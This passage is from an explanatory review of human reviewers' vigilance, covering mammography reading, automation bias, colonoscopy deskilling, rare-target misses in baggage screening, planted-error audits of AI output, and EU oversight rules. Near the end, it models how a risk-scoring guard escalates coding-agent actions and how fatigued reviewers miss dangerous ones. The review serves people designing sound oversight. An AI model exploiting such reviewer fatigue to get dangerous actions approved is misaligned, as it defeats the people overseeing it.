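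Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the share of women whom experts recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly, so the experts' overall accuracy improved. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference in recall rates is equivalent to 28,400 needless recalls a year.

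Differences between the women could have caused this pattern. If those at the top of the list had tended to have more suspicious images, experts would have recalled more of them without any change in how they worked. The researchers could check this because their data came from an earlier trial, described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014). In England, two experts examine every woman's mammograms, normally in the same order, so if both tire towards the end, they tire on the same women. For a random half of the batches, the trial's software reversed the order for one of the two experts.

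Reversing the order for one expert did not increase cancer detection, but it let the researchers separate the effect of time from differences between the women. One expert began with the women the other saw last, and both recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went on. The researchers also considered whether experts who chose long sessions were already quicker and less inclined to recall women. Recalls and reading times still fell when they looked only at sessions above a given length.

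The result for cancer detection is less precise than the one for recalls. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998, with a 95% interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. If the effect was steady over a session of 200 women, the best estimate is an 8% fall in detection (0.998^40 = 0.92), with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The study therefore rules out a collapse in attention, but not a small loss. Experts detected about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so an 8% fall would mean 0.6 fewer, compared with 14 fewer recalls.

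The working conditions also matter. The experts worked without AI and at their own pace, took breaks when they chose, and had to assess at least 5,000 women a year to keep their qualification. They knew that a second expert would examine the same images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts assess up to 200 women in a row if they wish, with few interruptions. They expect the result to apply to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology, but warn against assuming that it holds elsewhere. Even within breast screening, the best batch size may vary. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of a type of scan that produces more images per woman, accuracy tended to worsen when readers assessed more than 50 scans in one batch.

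### A small decline in Norway

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian screening programme between 2012 and 2018. Here too, radiologists became faster and flagged fewer women as they worked through a batch. The median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the tenth position to 23 seconds at the 150th. But the cancer detection rate also fell slightly, from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the tenth position to 3.6 at the 200th.

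That is a fall of about 10%, close to the English best estimate of 8%, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One reports a small significant decline and the other reports none.

The Norwegian figures have two weaknesses that the English ones don't. First, radiologists could rearrange their list, and colleagues probably told them about suspicious cases, which they then read first. The first three positions in a batch contained almost twice as many detected cancers as positions beyond the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left those three out of their main analysis, but reading suspicious cases first still left fewer cancers in the rest of the batch, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Second, the study had no data on cancers found between screenings, so it counted a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the woman, and it counted a cancer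 that both overlooked as a correct decision.

A falling detection rate can mean that radiologists have become worse at telling cancer from harmless tissue, or that they now want stronger evidence before they flag anyone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance around 1960, separates the two:

ability: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

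The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to flag. Applied to the Norwegian averages, the formulas give these results:

| Position in the batch | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Ability (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
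| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

Ability hardly changes, while the threshold rises steadily. The detection rates are too high because they leave out cancers that both radiologists missed, but the pattern agrees with the English researchers' interpretation of the two studies. They suggest that experts gradually spend less time searching each image and demand clearer signs of cancer. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether falling ability or a rising threshold explains the decline in laboratory tests like Mackworth's.

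The distinction matters to whoever organises the work, though not to the woman whose cancer goes undetected. If experts have lost the ability to see cancers, they need rest. If they have become stricter about what they flag, a break mainly makes them more lenient again, so they will find a few more cancers but also raise many more false alarms.

### Larger declines in the laboratory

Laboratory studies have found much larger changes. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments with radiologists and other trained readers. Detection fell by eight percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 sets of chest CT scans. Over 60 bone X-rays, detection stayed about the same and false alarms fell by 27 points. The mammography experiments had shorter sessions and showed no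 such decline. In one, detection rose by 15 points over 27 women's mammograms.

In these experiments, 41% to 76% of the images were abnormal, compared with about 1% of the women in English screening. Readers who initially expect the real-life rate have to adjust, so their behaviour may change during the session for reasons other than tiredness. The participants also knew that no patient depended on their answers. The CT experiment, which had by far the largest fall in detection, showed the images at a fixed speed, so it resembled Mackworth's clock more than a radiologist's normal work.

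### Faster decisions and fewer flags

The first section described review times that shrink while approvals hold steady as a possible warning sign of inattention. By the end of a long session, England's mammography experts spent 25% less time on each woman, and their approval rate, the share of women they cleared, had risen from 95.3% to 96.8%. A manager who saw only these two figures would have had good reason to suspect that the experts had stopped looking carefully.

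Giving the experts a break would probably have led to more needless recalls. Their recall rate at the start of a session was about 4.7% after a pause of at least 20 minutes and about 5% after a pause of eight hours or more. They seem to have needed time to settle into the work.

The mammography result shows that experts can speed up and flag less while missing few additional faults. Faster reviews and more approvals, including the rising approval of AI-written code, are therefore only a reason to check whether detection has changed. The result doesn't show that the code reviewers were still careful, since they worked under different conditions and over months instead of hours.

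### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

Unlike the English experts, who formed their own opinion of each image, a radiologist who works with AI also sees the AI's opinion, which can be wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how much this matters. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

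| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time after the AI suggested a wrong one. This is automation bias, and taking breaks or keeping sessions short would not prevent it.

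The experiment probably overstates the harm in practice. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than in systems in clinical use, and no patient was at risk. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided work. Some radiologists may have reached about 80% only because the correct suggestions helped them. If so, the loss compared with having no AI would be smaller.

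Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. But only nine readers took part, so there were very few at each level of experience.

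An AI system can also mislead reviewers by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening experts assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong, so the figures don't describe normal practice. The results suggest that experts treat the lack of a mark as evidence that an image is harmless.

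Telling people about the problem may not be enough. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, those given some deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it helped a little. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, so the weakness may not be specific to AI advice.

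### MASAI: AI decides who gets a second reader

If radiologists follow wrong suggestions so readily, AI could make screening worse overall. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system assessed each woman's mammograms and routed them to one or two radiologists.

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The average fell from two readings per woman to about 1.1, so at most about one woman in nine had a second reader. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

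To see how many cancers the radiologists missed, the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening therefore found 80.5% of the combined screening-detected and interval cancers with AI (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55)), and about 74% without it.

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This shows that screening with AI was not worse by more than the trial's preset limit, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure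 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The results of MASAI and the experiment with wrong suggestions are compatible. An AI system's errors can easily mislead radiologists even if the system helps them find more cancers overall, provided that it is usually right and points out cancers that people overlook. But MASAI measured the combined result of the AI, the radiologists and the routing, so it can't show how often a radiologist dropped a correct suspicion because the AI's assessment contradicted it, or how well the same radiologists would read scans without AI after using it for a year.

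### Colonoscopy: unaided skill after months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer. AI systems draw a box around possible polyps on the live video. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it.

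This share of patients is called the adenoma detection rate, but it isn't a detection rate in the sense used so far, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer of their patients have them.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine use. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

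The Norwegian trial of June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Before the trial, seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies and six had done more than 1,000.

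| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | While other patients were examined with AI | After the AI had been removed |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 29.7% and 30.0% |
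| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the different results. The Polish endoscopists alternated between procedures with and without AI, so they may have got used to waiting for the AI's box and searched less actively when it was missing. An earlier experiment found that endoscopists' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on, which supports this idea. If so, this would be a change of habit rather than a lasting loss of skill, and the doctors may recover once the AI is gone for good. Patients examined without AI in the meantime would still be worse off.

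The studies also measured different outcomes. The Polish study counted adenomas, which a laboratory confirms under the microscope, whereas the Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 mm, with endoscopists estimating the size by eye. Much of the benefit of AI in the randomised trial came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors who had used AI began to overlook mainly the smallest growths, only the Polish study could detect it. However, the Norwegian measure captures the more important misses, because larger polyps are more likely to become dangerous.

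Statistical power is another limit. Pedersen and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%, which takes about 1,400 procedures per phase by the formula in the section on Cursor. They planned for 688 per phase from experienced doctors and another 688 from less experienced ones. Only the two groups combined were large enough, but the main results are for each group separately.

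Among the experienced endoscopists, who are most comparable to the Polish ones, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which implies a later rate between about 23% and 31%. A lasting fall of six points, as in Poland, is therefore unlikely, but a fall of three or four points remains possible. The AI also hadn't raised these doctors' rate, which was 26.7% while they had it. They may have paid little attention to the AI, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

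The less experienced endoscopists did benefit while they had AI, and their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. After its removal the rate was 36.3%, still higher than before AI, but most of that difference came from a change in how the procedures were divided among the doctors. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates from the start, did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. If every doctor had kept exactly the same rate as before AI, the group's rate in that phase would still have been 35.8%. In the statistical model, which accounts for these differences between doctors, there is practically no change (odds ratio 1.03).

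These doctors also gained an average of about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and what they learned could have hidden a loss caused by AI. In the Polish study, six months was too short for much learning, but a change in the patients could have produced the fall. For example, if endoscopists used AI mainly for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without AI would have had fewer adenomas. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so neither can separate the effect of AI from other changes.

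The Polish study is thus a reason to keep measuring unaided performance wherever people use AI for only some of their cases, but it doesn't establish that they lose the skill permanently. The Norwegian trial is evidence against a large, lasting loss after a period of AI use, at least for polyps of 5 mm or more. It provides little evidence about what happens while doctors still rely on the system or after many years of using it.

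A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, and have both groups examine a random share of their patients unaided throughout. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would require about 840 unaided procedures in each group. Detecting a fall half as large would require about 3,500 per group, or 35 doctors doing 100 unaided procedures each. The study would need somewhat more than that because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

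## Airport baggage screening and other ways to keep reviewers attentive

Airport baggage screeners, like radiologists, search X-ray images for something they rarely find. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Rarity probably contributes to such misses, because people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

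### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one. When only 1% of the images contained a tool, they missed 30% and were much faster to decide that an image contained no tool. In 2007, Wolfe's group repeated the test with X-ray images of luggage. People missed 20% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

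Professional training doesn't prevent this. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested people who had just qualified for the job. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, and only the fourth set contained many. They found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, although practice may explain some of the gain.

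Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before reporting one, a large shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items didn't change significantly. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true average shift may be smaller, because the shifts were largest in the smallest studies.

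Asking for stronger evidence is sensible if all mistakes cost the same. An observer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should flag an item when

(chance of this evidence with a target) / (chance of it without one) > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where *p* is the prevalence. With equal costs, the evidence must favour a target by more than 1 to 1 at 50% prevalence, but by more than 99 to 1 at 1%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% falls back to 1 to 1. A missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, so screeners should not raise their threshold nearly as much as rarity alone would suggest. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this.

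People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that they then look at fewer objects in each image.

The effect applies to each kind of target separately. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found only 27% of those rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A code reviewer who often sees formatting errors could therefore overlook a rare security hole.

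If the effect carries over to AI output, reviewers will miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves. Suppose errors fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 90% to 70%. Missed errors then fall from 10 to 3 per 1,000 outputs. Users are still better off, but the errors that reach them have fallen by only 70%, compared with 90% for the errors the model makes.

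The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists what Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Detection rose only when the group used short bursts of trials with many targets and told people after each answer whether they had been right, but false alarms rose too. Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this didn't help.

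### Threat image projection

Airports use a related method, which many countries require. A threat image projection system inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message immediately appears identifying the image as a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes these practices.

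The system measures how often screeners detect inserted images during normal work. Real threats are too rare to calculate a detection rate from. But a screener who finds 90% of the inserted images may find a smaller share of real weapons if those look different or are harder to see. If the image library is small, screeners may also learn to recognise particular images, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding a real gun. Outsiders can't check how common this is, because the authorities keep the performance data secret.

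Inserted images may also help screeners find real threats, but the evidence is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at others, and screeners found the work more engaging. However, early adopters may also have better training or equipment.

Becker and colleagues' own experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, though the participants were students looking for letters rather than screeners looking for weapons. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with a planted T, followed by feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

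In the second experiment, the target could be a T or an O. When all the planted trials contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, but they didn't inspect more shapes than before. A fourth experiment showed that planted trials could help even without feedback, so the main benefit probably came from making targets seem more common.

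An airport that plants mostly guns may therefore get screeners who are good at finding guns but no better at finding explosives. The effect could be broader in practice, since the two letters had no features in common. In the earlier experiment by Wolfe's group with bursts of targets, detection improved even though the planted guns and knives were not the same ones that people later had to find.

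The number of planted targets was also unrealistically high. Spreading the 50 planted trials through the task raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. If an airport inserts an image into every fiftieth bag, targets still appear in only about 2% of bags, and at that rate people missed 46% of the targets in 2007.

### Sessions of 20 and 60 minutes

Airport rules commonly limit screeners to 20 or 30 minutes of continuously viewing baggage images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a workplace study that tested such a limit. One group of screeners kept to their usual 20-minute sessions, while the other could continue for up to 60 minutes and chose when to take a break. The researchers found no difference between the groups in the share of inserted threat images they detected.

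This fits the mammography evidence that experts who choose their own breaks can work for long periods without a clear loss of detection. It doesn't support making everyone work for an hour, because screeners in the second group could stop when they felt tired. Both groups also received inserted images, which may have kept them attentive, so a reviewer who sees no planted items for an hour might do worse.

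### Planting errors in AI output

A company can use the same method with people who review AI output. It takes an acceptable output, adds a known error and puts the result in the reviewer's queue without marking it. Approving the planted output must have no effect, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, and the verdict must be kept out of the training data.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate *d* of 80%. Another 50 errors might have given a different result, so the company needs a margin. A standard formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

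[d + z²/2n ± z × √(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96. The interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the reviewer may miss one error in nine or one in three.

The number of planted items a monthly check needs depends on what the company wants to learn. The last two rows use the formula from the section on Cursor for comparing two rates.

| Purpose | Planted errors per reviewer per month |
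|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 80% to within 10 points | about 60 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | about 250 |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 60% between two months | about 85 |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 70% between two months | about 300 |

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each output for six hours a day reads about 2,400 outputs in a month of 20 working days. Reviewing 50 planted errors takes two and a half hours a month, and reviewing 300 takes 15. With 50 each, a team of twenty reviews 1,000 planted errors a month, enough to estimate the team's average detection rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The company can combine three months of results to estimate each individual's rate to within about six points.

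The planted errors must be equally difficult from month to month. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers resolved 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. A company that plants easier errors in June than in May may see an improvement even if its reviewers have become less careful. It can avoid this by drawing errors at random from one large collection and never showing a reviewer the same error twice. The collection should include faults that users and audits have recently found, since planting only familiar kinds may draw reviewers' attention away from new ones.

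People must also agree that the planted items are errors. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judged 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. If a company plants an action that reviewers disagree about, a reviewer who approves it may be more tolerant of risk rather than inattentive.

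Planted errors reveal nothing about false alarms, so the company also has to check a sample of the outputs that reviewers reject.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is a poor trigger, because a reviewer with a steady 80% detection rate misses one in five planted errors. Even a rule requiring three misses in a row would flag this reviewer by chance in about one month out of four. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data for performance reviews. Reviewers would then have a reason to focus on spotting the tests.

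### Why people who use agents stop checking

Dissanayake and colleagues first asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several judged only the visible result, such as whether the program ran. Some knew they were being careless, and others realised it only after something went wrong.

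Mitchell and colleagues cite similar habits among experienced developers, who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code that passes its tests is correct. They also describe complaints that supervising coding agents is mind-numbing.

*Looks Fine to Me* tested 36 people on short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks didn't detect. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 79% of the defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they need help.

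In 65 of the 71 cases, these participants did more to check the code than run the required checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. But many of these efforts could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

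Programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed more defects (57%) than beginners (17%), though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A reviewer therefore has to be attentive and also know what could be wrong and how to test for it.

### Other ways to help reviewers

Companies can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it prevents the AI's answer from influencing the reviewer's first opinion and leaves a record for later audits. They don't test it, but the cancer-screening experiments with wrong AI suggestions show why it could help. For a classification or a medical image, it adds one complete decision to the reviewer's work. For a long program, forming an independent answer could mean writing the program. It takes less work for reviewers to list the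 likely faults, and a test for each, before they open the code. A good list for the billing task would have included refunds.

Rotation moves people to other tasks, or between work with and without AI. Yu and colleagues recommended it for code reviewers, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed it too, but neither group tested it. It could relieve tiredness and boredom, but it may also make reviews worse, because a reviewer who has just joined a project knows less about it, and England's mammography experts raised more false alarms at the start of each session. Rotation also leaves errors as rare as before, so the low-prevalence effect remains.

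Shorter queues give reviewers more time for each item or more rest. The airport comparison suggests that a fixed 20-minute limit adds little if people can choose their own breaks, but it doesn't show whether screeners would detect more if they inspected fewer bags per hour. A company could test this by randomly giving some reviewers 80 outputs a day instead of 120 and planting the same number of errors in both queues.

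Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skills reviewers need to judge its output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, again without a trial. Pedersen and colleagues suspected that switching between procedures with and without AI weakened the Polish endoscopists' unaided work. If they are right, longer periods without AI might be safer than alternating within a day, but nobody has compared the two schedules.

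Yu and colleagues also suggested auditing long runs of approvals. A long run is weak evidence of inattention when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of them and raises no false alarms still has a 40% chance of approving 100 outputs in a row. Auditing such a run often turns up no errors either. An auditor would have to read about 300 outputs, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error that a completely inattentive reviewer approved. Measuring attention with planted errors takes less time, but an audit can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

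Feedback can help or harm, depending on which outcomes reviewers hear about. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards reporting nothing was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Feedback on planted items has the opposite effect because each planted item contains a target. Companies should tell reviewers promptly about the errors they missed, but not confirm every correct approval.

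Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. No comparison group continued without seeing its results, so practice may explain some of the gain. The benefit may also be brief. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this result is very uncertain.

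False feedback also changes behaviour. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that both measures reduced the effect. But telling reviewers they missed errors that never existed would be dishonest, and they would probably stop believing the feedback once they found out. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer.

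Second readers are the most expensive option. If two people each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%, and the pair detects 96%. But people tend to miss the same difficult items. With a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, both miss

0.2² + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.104,

or about 10%, so the pair detects 90%. The pair also raises more false alarms if either person can reject an output. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect as mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known targets did not improve detection over double screening, so planted items may not be enough to replace the second reader.

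### When asking more often catches less

Agents that ask for approval also determine how much work their reviewers have. Turan models this for a guard, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard escalates it, meaning that a person must approve or reject it. In the model, the person's reliability after ℓ escalations is

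r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, or the number of actions they can review before their reliability starts to fall. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by *s*, which Turan sets at 0.02, until the chance reaches a minimum *r*_min of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

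Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the 50 with the highest risk scores include 18 of the dangerous ones. If the guard escalates those 50, the reviewer's average reliability is 87%, and they catch about 16 dangerous actions. If the guard escalates all 100, the reviewer also sees the other two dangerous actions, but average reliability falls to 56%, and they catch only about 11. These estimates assume that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue.

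Turan ran the model on the 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, with risk scores from a real language model.

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, not a study of people. Turan chose the reliability curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from this choice. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, which no real reviewer is, and never recovers by taking a break. Only one person decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous.

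The argument for escalating less depends mostly on how low real reviewers' reliability falls as their attention drops. If the minimum were 80% instead of 20% in the example with 100 actions, the reviewer would catch 17.2 dangerous actions on average when the guard escalates everything and 16.5 when it escalates half. Escalating everything would then be safer, though it would take twice as many reviews. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts, but their detection rate was already low at the start, and nobody has measured the whole curve for people who review agents' actions.

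The model also leaves out the low-prevalence effect, which would strengthen the case for asking less often. When the guard escalates only the riskiest half, 36% of the actions in the queue are dangerous, compared with 20% when it escalates everything, so reviewers should be more willing to reject actions. The company would still have to send reviewers a random sample of low-scoring actions to find out how many dangerous ones the guard lets through.

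Companies can measure whether their own reviewers catch fewer errors as the day goes on by planting errors at random positions in the queue and comparing early and late detection rates. With 1,000 planted errors a month across a team, half early and half late, a company could reliably detect a fall of about seven percentage points from a rate near 80%. If detection stays level, the team can take on more escalations. If it falls steeply, raising the guard's threshold may stop more dangerous actions than asking people to review more.

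## What EU and US rules ask of systems that keep changing and of their overseers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both regulate AI systems that change after release, but neither expressly requires anyone to keep measuring how many faults a reviewer catches. Companies that plant errors in their reviewers' queues to measure this generally do so by choice. The AI Act requires the organisations that build and use a system to provide for competent human oversight. The FDA can authorise a plan for changing a medical device before the changes are made.

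### Which systems the EU rules cover, and from when

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of what it is used for, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Ordinary use of ChatGPT, Cursor or Claude Code isn't high-risk, but software that reads mammograms usually is.

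These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Neither the technical standards nor the national enforcement authorities were ready on time.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could release a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and stay exempt as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The Omnibus doesn't define a significant change, so it's unclear whether retraining the same model on new data would end the exemption. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged,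 even when an update would improve them.

It is also unclear when the monitoring duty starts. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the Omnibus brought the start date forward to 2 August 2026 for systems in many regulated products. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk and set the requirements it must meet, so a provider would have little to monitor until those rules apply.

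### Duties to the overseer

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission publishes the law's current text article by article. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

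- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

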